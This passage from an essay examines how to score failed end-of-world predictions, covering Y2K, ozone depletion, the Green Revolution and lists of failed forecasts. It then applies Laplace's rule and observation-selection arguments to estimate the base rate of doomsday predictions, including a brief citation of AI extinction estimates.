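Programmers had also found many faults in advance. The Senate committee reported in 1999 that about half of America's major corporations had experienced some Y2K disruption by March 1998. Koskinen told his interviewer that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped, leaving the county unable to pay benefits or its own staff. That estimate is specific, though it came from people with a reason to think their work had been worthwhile.

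Embedded chips turned out to be a much smaller problem, because most of them did not depend on the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests had lowered the expected rate to 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. For 50 billion chips, that would mean half a million failures instead of at least a billion.

### Places that did little about Y2K

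The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspapers before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that repairing systems after they failed ("fix on failure") would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Surveys in the United States had found many small businesses unready. Yet all of these countries and businesses got through January 2000 with only minor trouble.

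Quiggin also points to a test that was available before the date change. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, when some of their software would already have had to handle the new date. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped to raise the alarm, expected 35 percent of failures during 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent later that year, or about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is strong evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence about individual banks, which had been repairing their software for years by then.

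Defenders of the repairs have several explanations for why those who prepared little had few problems. The Senate committee suggests that late starters did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, that multinational companies fixed their foreign branches, and that some organisations switched to manual operation or turned their computers' clocks back. Koskinen adds that much equipment in poorer countries was analogue and had no dates in it. Late starters also learned from early ones. For instance, after about a year of testing, engineers knew that lifts were safe, so nobody else needed to check them. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and World Bank helped set up, the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents.

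Some countries also under-reported their problems. Thirty-two, including Germany and Britain, officially reported no incidents, although news services had found many there. Bennett thought that people abroad were "simply embarrassed" about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. However embarrassed they were, countries could not have hidden a national blackout the way they could hide a faulty payroll.

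Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. He also asks why Australia didn't copy other people's work if doing so was so cheap. Part of the answer is that somebody had to do the work before others could copy it. Still, these explanations don't easily account for how much spending varied. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center says that countries more dependent on computers spent proportionately more, but the index already adjusts for how many systems they had.

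Incentives help explain why organisations overspent and why some offices checked even their microwave ovens. Managers risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they recommended waiting and something failed, but they could claim success if they recommended checking everything and nothing failed.

Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in an essay titled *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that nobody had seriously evaluated the programme. But the two sides agree on more than that suggests. In the comments, a software engineer described finding faults in systems for laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Another commenter, who had worked in system support, accepted that bureaucrats had gone too far. Quiggin agreed that repairs to critical systems in large organisations had been necessary and successful.

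The technical prediction about Y2K, that unrepaired software would mishandle the date and some important systems would fail, was correct. Programmers found the faults, and people who skipped the updates had the predicted trouble. It is harder to say how bad things would have been without the repairs. Koskinen thought that if work had stopped in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange would have been unable to open and banks could not have worked out what they owed. That is plausible, but nobody has modeled that scenario and checked it. He was also comparing the repairs with doing nothing, when the real alternative was to do fewer of them and to do them later.

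The apocalyptic prediction was wrong, even allowing for the repairs. Countries that made few repairs did not collapse. If ten poorly prepared countries had each run an independent one-in-four risk of a national breakdown, the chance of all ten escaping would have been about 6 percent. Many doomsayers had also taken the repairs into account and predicted that the job was too big to finish in time.

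### The ozone layer

The case that a warning prevented serious harm is much stronger for ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. The basic chemistry is short:

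1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then start again, and it destroys thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

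Scientists correctly identified the cause of ozone loss but predicted its size and location poorly. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the world's ozone, and by 1984 it had cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. The falling estimates were badly misleading because the models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones during the polar winter.

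In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under those terms, so governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

Several teams have since used climate models to simulate the "world avoided", in which nobody controlled CFCs. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modeled what would have happened if production of ozone-destroying chemicals had grown by 3 percent a year. The world would have lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, when the summer sun in cities such as Washington would have burned fair skin in about five minutes. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Paul Young and colleagues calculated in 2021 that uncontrolled growth would have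 added about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, partly because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

These models are credible because, given actual emissions, they reproduce the loss of ozone up to the 1990s and the slow improvement since. Susan Solomon and colleagues found in 2016 that the September ozone hole over Antarctica had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and that falling chlorine levels explained more than half of the change.

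Countries share one atmosphere, so researchers can't measure the effect of banning CFCs by comparing a country that banned them with one that didn't. Violations of the ban provided a partial substitute for that comparison. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly, as expected from the chemistry, and the decline sped up again after emissions dropped.

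The weakest part of the world-avoided simulations is the assumption that industry would keep increasing CFC production by 3 percent a year until 2065, even as crops failed and people sunburned within minutes. Ehrlich made a similar mistake when he assumed that farmers would not adapt. Governments would surely have acted at some point, so the figures show the harm that CFCs could have done rather than the difference that this one treaty made. But CFCs stay in the air for so long that even a delay would have been very harmful.

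Recovery is slow for the same reason. According to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty.

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that people constantly predict disasters from technology that don't happen, and he lists the replacement of CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. He acknowledges that wealthy countries made cleaner technology compulsory, which undermines his use of the example, because industry had little reason to abandon a cheap and profitable gas until scientists warned of the danger and governments acted. The successful warning was about skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage, and none of the simulations shows that CFCs would have wiped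 out humanity.

### Famine and the Green Revolution

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Econlib's profile of Merton describes predictions of mass starvation as self-defeating, because the warnings "helped spur scientific breakthroughs" in farming. That is partly true, but the warnings that helped came well before Ehrlich's.

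The Rockefeller Foundation began its breeding programme in Mexico in 1943, and Borlaug joined the next year. The programme was first meant to help Mexican farmers, who were losing wheat to a fungal disease. Alarm about population grew after 1948, when two American conservationists, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, published bestsellers on the subject. By 1951 the foundation's advisers were arguing that hunger in crowded countries would help communism spread, and wanted to extend the Mexican work abroad. In 1959 a Ford Foundation team warned that India would be 28 million tons short of grain by 1966 if output kept growing at its current rate. In 1960 the two foundations set up a rice research institute in the Philippines, which released its first famous variety in 1966.

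People funded some of the research because they feared famine, though ordinary plant breeding and Cold War politics also contributed. India already had the new wheat when Ehrlich's book came out, so the book deserves none of the credit. Borlaug was also worried about population growth, and in his 1970 Nobel lecture he urged governments to slow it, calling the new crops a temporary success that would give humanity a breathing space.

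New crop varieties spread slowly in sub-Saharan Africa, where food production per person fell between the 1960s and the 1980s. This suggests that the new varieties may have helped prevent famine elsewhere. But African farmers also had less irrigation, and wars and bad government caused or worsened many of the region's famines.

In 2003, the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin published a model of a world without the new crops. They estimated that if developing countries had gained no improved varieties after 1965, their harvests per hectare would have been about a fifth lower by 2000. Food prices would have been 35 to 66 percent higher, which would have led farmers elsewhere to plant more, but people in developing countries would still have had 13 to 14 percent fewer calories. Another 32 to 42 million young children would have been malnourished. A model of farmers and markets is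 harder to check than a model of ozone, but the results support the conclusion that the new crops prevented a great deal of hunger, and probably many deaths, though their absence would not have produced famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted.

### Nuclear restraint

These tests cannot determine whether warnings prevented a nuclear war. Physicists know what the bombs would do, and governments fixed particular faults. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, and American engineers added coded locks to many weapons. But researchers cannot compare the Cold War with one in which nobody took these precautions, and nobody has a reliable model of how leaders decide to fight. Even without campaigners, fear of retaliation or luck alone might have kept the peace.

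### How to score an averted disaster

A fair scoring rule has to separate two claims that warnings often mix: "this will happen" and "this will happen unless we act". If good evidence shows that people averted a disaster, the second claim can count as a hit, and the first should count as neither a hit nor a miss. The first claim was literally false, but its failure doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, which is what critics want to use the record to show.

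The rule needs two limits to stop forecasters from using it as the rat preventers would. A dated forecast that fails counts as a miss until someone produces evidence that action prevented the disaster. Forecasters who said that no action could help get a miss even if action did help, because they were wrong to rule it out.

| Prediction | "This will happen" | "This will happen unless we act" |
|---|---|---|
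| Y2K will stop important computer systems | Neither | Hit |
| Y2K will bring down society | Miss | Miss |
| CFCs will destroy much of the ozone layer | Neither | Hit |
| Hunger will get much worse in poor countries | Neither | Probable hit |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone does | Miss | Not claimed |
| Nuclear war will come by a stated date | Miss, unless new evidence appears | Unsettled |

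Under this rule, several good warnings no longer count as false alarms, but none of them predicted the end of the world. Critics should therefore stop citing the warnings about ozone depletion and the ones that led to ordinary Y2K repairs, but they can still cite the predictions that society would collapse in 2000.

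## How failed predictions have been counted

Critics who say that doomsday predictions always fail usually rely on someone else's list. The main lists mostly contain whatever predictions their compilers came across, and some compilers looked only for failures. The totals depend heavily on what the compilers noticed and what they counted as an apocalypse.

### Wikipedia's list

Volunteers maintain Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for apocalyptic events and can add any prediction that a published source describes. In late 2026 the list had 181 entries for dates that had passed, from a Jewish revolt against Rome in AD 66 to von Foerster's doomsday on 13 November 2026. A hundred of those dates fall after 1900, and 17 fall in 2000.

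None of the 181 predicted ends of the world happened. Only about 140 different people or groups made these predictions, and the exact number depends on whether followers count separately from their leader. Harold Camping, the American evangelist Herbert Armstrong, and Edgar Whisenant, who published 88 reasons why the rapture would come in 1988, have four entries each, and Camping's cover six dates. The Jehovah's Witnesses and their founder have six entries. Together, these four sources account for about a tenth of the list.

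Very few of the entries are secular. The six clear cases are three comet scares, the Y2K bug, von Foerster's equation and *The Jupiter Effect*, a 1974 book which argued that an alignment of the planets would set off disasters in 1982. There are about ten if we include mixed cases, such as the Maya calendar scare of 2012. Even the six clear cases have little to do with extinction. The main disaster in *The Jupiter Effect* was an earthquake in California, and the astronomer Camille Flammarion is on the list for saying that gas from Halley's Comet could "possibly" end all life in 1910. The list is mostly religious date-setting and has almost no secular predictions that humanity would die out by a given date.

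Several entries should not count as failed predictions at all:

- Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, supposedly foretold that the world would end in 1881. The verse first appeared in a book published in 1862, and in 1873 it turned out to be a forgery. Some people did expect the end in 1881, but the ancient prophecy never existed.
- The entry for 1 January 1000 describes clerics predicting the end, riots and pilgrims heading for Jerusalem. Many historians doubt that any of this happened.
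- The entry for 1346 to 1351 concerns Europeans who took the Black Death as a sign of the end. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people. Anyone who expected mass death was right, although history did not end.
- Isaac Newton appears under 2060, among the dates still to come. Newton had calculated that the end would not come before 2060, partly to discourage people from predicting earlier dates. The list also has him predicting that Christ's thousand-year reign would begin in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with this.

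Wikipedia's editors keep these entries but note the problem in most of them. A reader who only counts the rows will miss those notes.

The list also has large gaps. It leaves out Paul Ehrlich, Bertrand Russell's 1950 forecast and C. P. Snow's certainty about nuclear explosions, which are the most relevant cases for judging scientists and intellectuals. It also lacks some religious predictions. JWfacts' *Doomsday predictions*, drawn largely from a few books, has six dates between 1260 and 1367. Wikipedia's list omits two of them, including Gerard of Poehlde's prediction that Satan would destroy the Church in 1306.

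A website called the Doomsday Scoreboard listed a much higher total of 278 failed predictions in January 2026, with 15 pending and two active, according to Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026). Both active entries are doubtful. One comes from *The Fourth Turning* (1997), in which William Strauss and Neil Howe predicted an American crisis between 2005 and 2026 on the scale of the Civil War or the Great Depression, neither of which ended the world. The other is *The Limits to Growth*, which the site gives an end year of 2026, although the book's warning covered a hundred years from 1972.

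Readers quickly noticed the problem. In a discussion of the site on the technology forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, one reader asked what would qualify as a successful prediction, and another said that the site needed to define an apocalypse. Without a definition, the compiler can count a forecast of a depression as a failed prediction of apocalypse if no depression comes, but would be unlikely to count it as a successful one if a depression did come.

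### Predictions of climate apocalypse

The most systematic tally covers climate change. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, studied how people communicate extreme forecasts and how others receive them. The two researchers, both at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe, beginning with the first Earth Day in 1970. The university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), gives the main results:

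| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictions whose date had passed by the end of 2020 | 48 of 79 (61%) |
| Expired predictions that came true | None |
| Predictions that mentioned no uncertainty about the date | 43% |
| Scientists' predictions that mentioned uncertainty | 81% |
| Other people's predictions that mentioned uncertainty | Under half |
| Average time to the catastrophe, 11 predictions before 2000 | 22 years |
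| Average time to the catastrophe, 68 later predictions | 21 years |

In the last two rows, the average forecast puts the catastrophe about two decades away even as the years pass. This is a problem for the forecasters, because a danger with a fixed date should get closer. The comparison is weak because it rests on only 11 early predictions and because the later ones often came from different people worried about different events. It still fits a familiar pattern in which people choose a date close enough to alarm an audience but far enough away that they won't soon be embarrassed.

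Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". If someone correctly predicts human extinction, nobody will be left to record the success, so every extinction forecast that anyone can score is wrong, even if the risk was high. The remark does not hold for lesser disasters. People would be around to notice a collapse of civilisation, a famine or a dead ocean, so forecasters who predicted those had a chance to be proved right. The 48 failures are evidence about forecasts of that kind.

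Rode and Fischbeck (2019) write on the data page for *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* that they used internet searches and other online sources to find statements by public figures. They give no rule for which statements to include. They also found that predictions mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. A web search is therefore more likely to miss cautious predictions than confident ones, so the true share of forecasters who admitted no uncertainty may well be lower than 43 percent.

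The expired predictions also differ from the rest because most of them had short deadlines. At most 11 of the 48 that had expired by the end of 2020 were early ones, so at least 37 were made after 2000 and must have given the world about twenty years or less. A prediction made in 2005 about 2050 could not yet have failed. The record shows that people who predicted a climate catastrophe within a few years were wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts for the middle of the century.

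It isn't always clear that an expired prediction has failed, either. Prince Charles, now King Charles III, warned in 2009 that the world had eight years to save itself from irretrievable ecosystem collapse. Like Greta Thunberg's five years, that was a deadline for action, so its passing did not prove him wrong. The better evidence against him is that he kept replacing expired deadlines with new ones, as Rode points out in the press release.

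Fischbeck does not think the failures discredit climate science. He thinks forecasters usually go wrong when they predict how a physical change will affect people. A forecast of higher seas may be sound even if a forecast of drowned cities is not, because people can build walls, move or cut emissions. This useful distinction suggests scoring the predicted physical change separately from its predicted effect on people.

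Dated predictions of human extinction are rare even in this field. Guy McPherson, a retired University of Arizona ecologist, said in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity by 2026. Most climate scientists thought this absurd. Over eight billion people are alive in December 2026, so his prediction is about to fail.

### Lists made for an argument

Political campaigners have produced the most widely shared lists of failed environmental predictions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation, published one called *Wrong Again* in September 2019, just before a worldwide climate strike. It reproduces old newspaper cuttings, many of them first collected by the blogger Tony Heller. The Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) reported that the list had 30 predictions and that none had come true. *Wrong Again* has 29 headings, of which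 seven are about global cooling and five are about when the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice.

Some of these predictions plainly failed. The cuttings give 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018 as dates for the disappearance of Arctic ice, and the Arctic still had ice in each of those summers. But an ice-free Arctic summer would not be an apocalypse, and other headings misrepresent what people said. The table compares seven headings with the original claims.

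| Heading | Original claim | Fair to call it a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1969: Everyone will vanish in "blue steam" by 1989 | The same, "unless we're extremely lucky" | Yes |
| 1971: New ice age coming | Air pollution would cool the earth by six degrees | Doubtful, since pollution never grew as much as assumed |
| 1972: Ice age by 2070 | A date still decades away | Not yet |
| 1974: Ozone loss a "great peril to life" | CFCs would damage the ozone layer | No, governments banned the CFCs |
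| 1989: Seas to "obliterate" nations by 2000 | Nations could vanish later if warming wasn't reversed by 2000 | No |
| 1989: New York's West Side Highway under water by 2019 | Under water in 40 years if carbon dioxide doubled | Not yet |
| 2000: Children won't know what snow is | Snow would become very rare in Britain within a few years | Yes, but it concerned British weather |

Ehrlich's remark about blue steam is the only one of the seven that describes human extinction, though he can hardly have meant it literally. The Daily Signal column on the list gives his full sentence, including the exception for luck that the heading leaves out. The exception doesn't excuse the prediction, because by saying that only extreme luck could prevent the disaster, he was still claiming that it was very likely.

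The claim about drowned nations comes from an Associated Press interview with Noel Brown, a United Nations environment official. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) found that 2000 was Brown's deadline for reversing global warming, and that the studies behind the article covered the period to 2100 or beyond. In 1990 the UN's climate panel projected a sea level rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed high, which is close to more recent projections. Brown's wording was alarmist, but the heading presented it as a forecast he hadn't made.

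The highway story changed as people retold it. In 1988 the journalist Bob Reiss asked the climate scientist James Hansen what the view from his New York office would be in 40 years if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had doubled. Reiss reported this correctly in a book, but told a Salon reporter by phone in 2001 that the period was 20 years. ClimateHawk (2011) traced the mistake in *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway* by comparing the two versions and quoting both men. The heading's date of 2019 fits neither version. Hansen's answer still looks implausible to many readers, but its condition has not been met. The 40 years end in 2028, and carbon dioxide is at about 430 parts per million, far short of the 560 that would be double the pre-industrial level.

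*The big list of failed climate predictions* (Watts, 2014) is longer and even less selective. It contains 107 items that a reader of Watts's climate-sceptic blog had sent in, and it appeared in the papers of a 2022 hearing in the US House of Representatives. Dozens of the items are predictions that European winters will become milder. One concerns snow in the Alps in 2085. Another is a warning from the climate modeller Myles Allen against basing irreversible investments on very detailed local forecasts.

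These compilers looked for failures, so their lists can't show how often environmental predictions fail. Hugo (2022), in *Many climate predictions do come true*, rated as false a claim by the activist Charlie Kirk that no environmentalist prediction had ever come true, noting that scientists had correctly predicted how fast the earth would warm. Accurate temperature forecasts refute Kirk's claim, but they don't make forecasts of social collapse reliable.

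### What a sound dataset needs

A usable dataset would have to include predictions that came true, as some predictions of mass death have. In 1887 Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another, followed by famine, disease and the fall of old monarchies. The First World War killed about nine million soldiers, and by its end the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies had fallen. Engels gave no date, but he was right about the scale, and he appears on none of these lists. Leaving out such cases makes predictions of mass death look less reliable than they are. It doesn't change the success rate of extinction predictions, which is zero however anyone collects them.

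Researchers who wanted to do the job properly would need to take these steps:

1. Fix the sampling rule before looking at any outcomes. They could, for example, read every tenth issue of several newspapers and scientific journals since 1900 and record every prediction of disaster.
2. Copy the exact wording from the original source, including phrases such as "unless we're extremely lucky".
3. Record the date, and whether it is a date for the disaster or a deadline for preventing it.
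4. Record the severity, keeping extinction, collapse and mass death apart from smaller harms.
5. Record the probability, if the forecaster gave one, so that a 10 percent warning doesn't count as a failed certainty.
6. Record any condition, and check whether it was met.
7. Have at least two people who did not collect the predictions score them separately, and publish their disagreements.

Counts of failed predictions should also include who made each prediction and what method they used, so that readers don't mistake Camping's six dates for predictions by six different people.

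Dates matter because a forecaster who doesn't give one can always claim to be early. The New York Times' obituary of Ehrlich called his predictions "premature", according to a critical article on the personal finance site HumbleDollar (2026). But he predicted famine in the 1970s, so that prediction was wrong rather than early. The blog Fabius Maximus (2018) asked readers to help list climate forecasts that had an event, a date and a source others could check.

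Even good researchers would be unable to score many old predictions. The foundation Open Philanthropy found that historical forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and that checking even precise ones may require information that is secret, unreliable or lost. Such predictions should stay in the dataset, marked as unscorable. Dropping them would overstate how often forecasters made clear claims, and counting them as failures would repeat the mistake in the existing lists.

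Another approach is to choose forecasters first and then score their predictions, as the software engineer Dan Luu did with well-known futurists. The poor performers tended to explain everything by one big idea, such as coming environmental doom or endless economic growth, and they rarely examined their past mistakes. This method makes it harder to quote only the embarrassing predictions, though the results still depend on who counts as a well-known futurist.

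As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built a dataset of end-of-world predictions that meets all these requirements. The closest project, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected new forecasts rather than past predictions. From June to October 2022, it asked specialists, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, for the probability of disasters involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the project, which also collected dozens of shorter-term forecasts. The organisers fixed the questions, dates and levels of severity in advance, and every answer included a number.

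Scorers can already check some of the short-term answers, but the main questions about extinction run to 2100. Repeating the survey every few years would show whether forecasters keep moving the danger to later dates, as economists have been able to do for US inflation forecasts since the 1960s. It would not fill the gap in the historical record, because participants were answering an organiser's questions, while most of the predictions on the existing lists came from people who had chosen to issue a warning.

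## Turning the record into a probability

Suppose a sound dataset contained 200 expired end-of-world predictions, roughly as many as the existing lists, and all of them were wrong. According to premise 2, this record gives the base rate for new predictions, and the simplest base rate is 0 out of 200, or zero. But a probability of zero means that no such prediction could ever come true, and 200 failures can't show that. Similarly, rolling a pair of dice 30 times without getting a double six doesn't show that double sixes are impossible.

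### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century. His rule for the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(hits + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no hits in 200 trials, it gives 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. The reasoning behind it has three steps:

1. Before looking at the record, treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.
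2. Weight each rate by how well it fits the record. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200 failures, that chance is 13 percent if p is 1 percent, but less than 0.01 percent if p is 5 percent.
3. Take the weighted average of all the rates. With no hits, it comes to 1/(n + 2).

The answer is the chance that the next prediction comes true by its date, not a yearly risk. It covers every kind of ending the 200 people predicted, including the rapture, so human extinction would be only part of it.

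### How many of the failures are independent?

Laplace's rule works only if the trials are independent, which means that once you know the success rate, knowing the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the result of another. Suppose a newspaper prints a wrong weather forecast and a reader checks it in 200 copies. The reader has found one mistake and should enter one failure into the formula, not 200.

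Many end-of-world predictions resemble those copies, since one false assumption explains the failure of every date calculated from the Bible. It might therefore be fairer to count lines of reasoning instead of predictions. One person could list ten: biblical arithmetic, private visions, ancient calendars, comets and planets, bombers, nuclear war, famine, exhausted resources, computer failure and climate collapse. Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent. Another person could merge these into religion, astronomy, war, the environment and technology, which gives 1/7, or 14 percent. All three calculations use the same history, but the highest answer is almost thirty times the lowest.

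Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They estimate how many independent answers a sample is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how closely the answers resemble one another, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for exact copies. If ρ is 0.1, then 200 predictions are worth about 10 independent ones, and if it is 0.2, they are worth about 5. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it shows that a fairly weak connection between predictions is enough to shrink the evidence enormously. Nobody has measured ρ for end-of-world predictions.

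This is a problem for critics who trace all prophecies of doom to a single human impulse, as Recht does when he connects millenarian cults to *The Limits to Growth*. The more the predictions have in common, the fewer independent failures there are. A good reply is that if fear of AI comes from the same impulse, the whole run of failures counts against it, just as Camping's failures count against the next date someone derives from the book of Daniel. The strength of this reply depends on premise 3, the claim that the AI prediction is of the same kind.

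The 8.3 percent figure doesn't support fears about AI either. It is high because Laplace's rule starts at 50 percent, before any trials, and ten trials are too few to move the estimate far from there.

### The starting assumption

A starting point of 50 percent is hard to defend. Nobody should think that the first person who ever predicted the end of the world had an even chance of being right. The general version of Laplace's rule lets the user choose a different prior, which is the estimate held before seeing the record:

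(hits + a) / (trials + a + b)

The prior estimate is a / (a + b), and the larger a and b are, the more trials it takes to change it. Laplace's rule sets both to 1. Statisticians often set both to 0.5, which still gives a prior estimate of 50 percent but makes rates near 0 and 100 percent more likely than those in between. The table shows the estimates that four priors give when there are no hits.

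| Prior estimate | a and b | After 200 failures | After 10 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 1 and 1 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 14% |
| 50% (alternative) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1 and 99 | 0.33% | 0.91% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 1 and 999 | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who starts at 1 percent is still at nearly 1 percent after five or ten failures, so it hardly matters whether there were five independent lines of reasoning or ten. Their answer comes almost entirely from the prior. A reader can say that the record itself makes the probability low only if they believe that most of the 200 failures were independent.

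Freitas-Groff ran into the same difficulty in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, where the trials were past inventions that might have seemed threatening when they were new. None of them has caused human extinction. With a and b set to 0.5, the formula puts the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction at 0.61 percent for about 81 inventions counted one by one, and at 6.33 percent for about seven groups of inventions. Freitas-Groff warns that the estimates "depend heavily on the prior", because nobody has ever observed human extinction. After trying many other reference classes, including animal species and faulty products, Freitas-Groff arrived at probabilities of extinction by superhuman AI before 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Although that range is wide, most of the classes gave no support to a claim that extinction is more likely than not.

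### Only survivors can count

For extinction predictions, the zero in the formula has another weakness, because survivors will count no hits whether the danger was tiny or enormous. Rode and Fischbeck noticed this problem in their climate tally. It is a case of observation selection, the distortion that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on whether physics experiments or cosmic accidents could destroy the Earth, points out that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far.

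Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates the effect with a toy model. Suppose half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe, and one in ten of the stricken planets keeps some inhabitants. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9 percent, have a catastrophe in their past. If the people on those planets took their history as typical, they would put the risk at 9 percent when it was really 50 percent. If no one survived on any stricken planet, the people on the other 500 would put the risk at zero.

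The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees that survival is misleading in this way. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, introduced Thomas's paper to the Effective Altruism Forum and was more than 80 percent sure of eventually agreeing with it fully. A commenter called trammell gave an example, which is easiest to follow with many planets. Of 1,000 planets, 500 are safe, and the other 500 each have a 50 percent chance per year of an eruption that kills everyone. After one year, people remain on all 500 safe planets and on about 250 dangerous ones. Anyone alive in the second year should therefore lower their probability of living on a dangerous planet from a half to a third. The adjustment would be the same if the eruption were replaced by harmless rain and a year passed without any.

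According to trammell, the older papers were right that a record of zero doesn't justify an estimate of zero, but they gave the wrong reason. Someone who has never seen rain in a new town shouldn't conclude that it never rains there, and Laplace's rule already corrects for that mistake without a special allowance for extinction. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that a small effect can remain if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. In an example with two planets, the estimate of danger was 38.5 percent instead of 35.7, though Finnveden doubts that even this small effect is real.

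Thomas's side has the better argument. Survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so surviving is evidence of safety. The longer people have been exposed to the danger, the stronger that evidence is. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this idea to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. They assumed a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have given it only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly lower than that, and probably below 1 in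 87,000 a year.

They also tested whether observation selection could have misled them. Perhaps a species needs a very long time to develop science, so only lucky survivors can do the calculation. In their simplest model, this could loosen the limits by at most a factor of two, because if extinction were very likely in any given year, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would look back on a short history. The bias became severe only when they assumed that developing science takes a nearly fixed length of time, which they thought implausible.

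Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face. The same formula shows why. A yearly extinction risk of 3 percent would have given humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test. Our survival is therefore fairly good evidence against yearly risks above 3 percent, but that is a very weak limit. Powerful AI is much newer, and its yearly risk may not be constant.

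Observation selection therefore weakens the critics' argument less than their opponents often suppose. An extinction prediction whose date has passed is still wrong, because people are alive. Observation selection also barely affects predictions of collapse, mass death or divine judgement, since nearly all of them allowed for witnesses. Discarding every extinction prediction would leave almost the whole record in place.

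### How often mass death has happened

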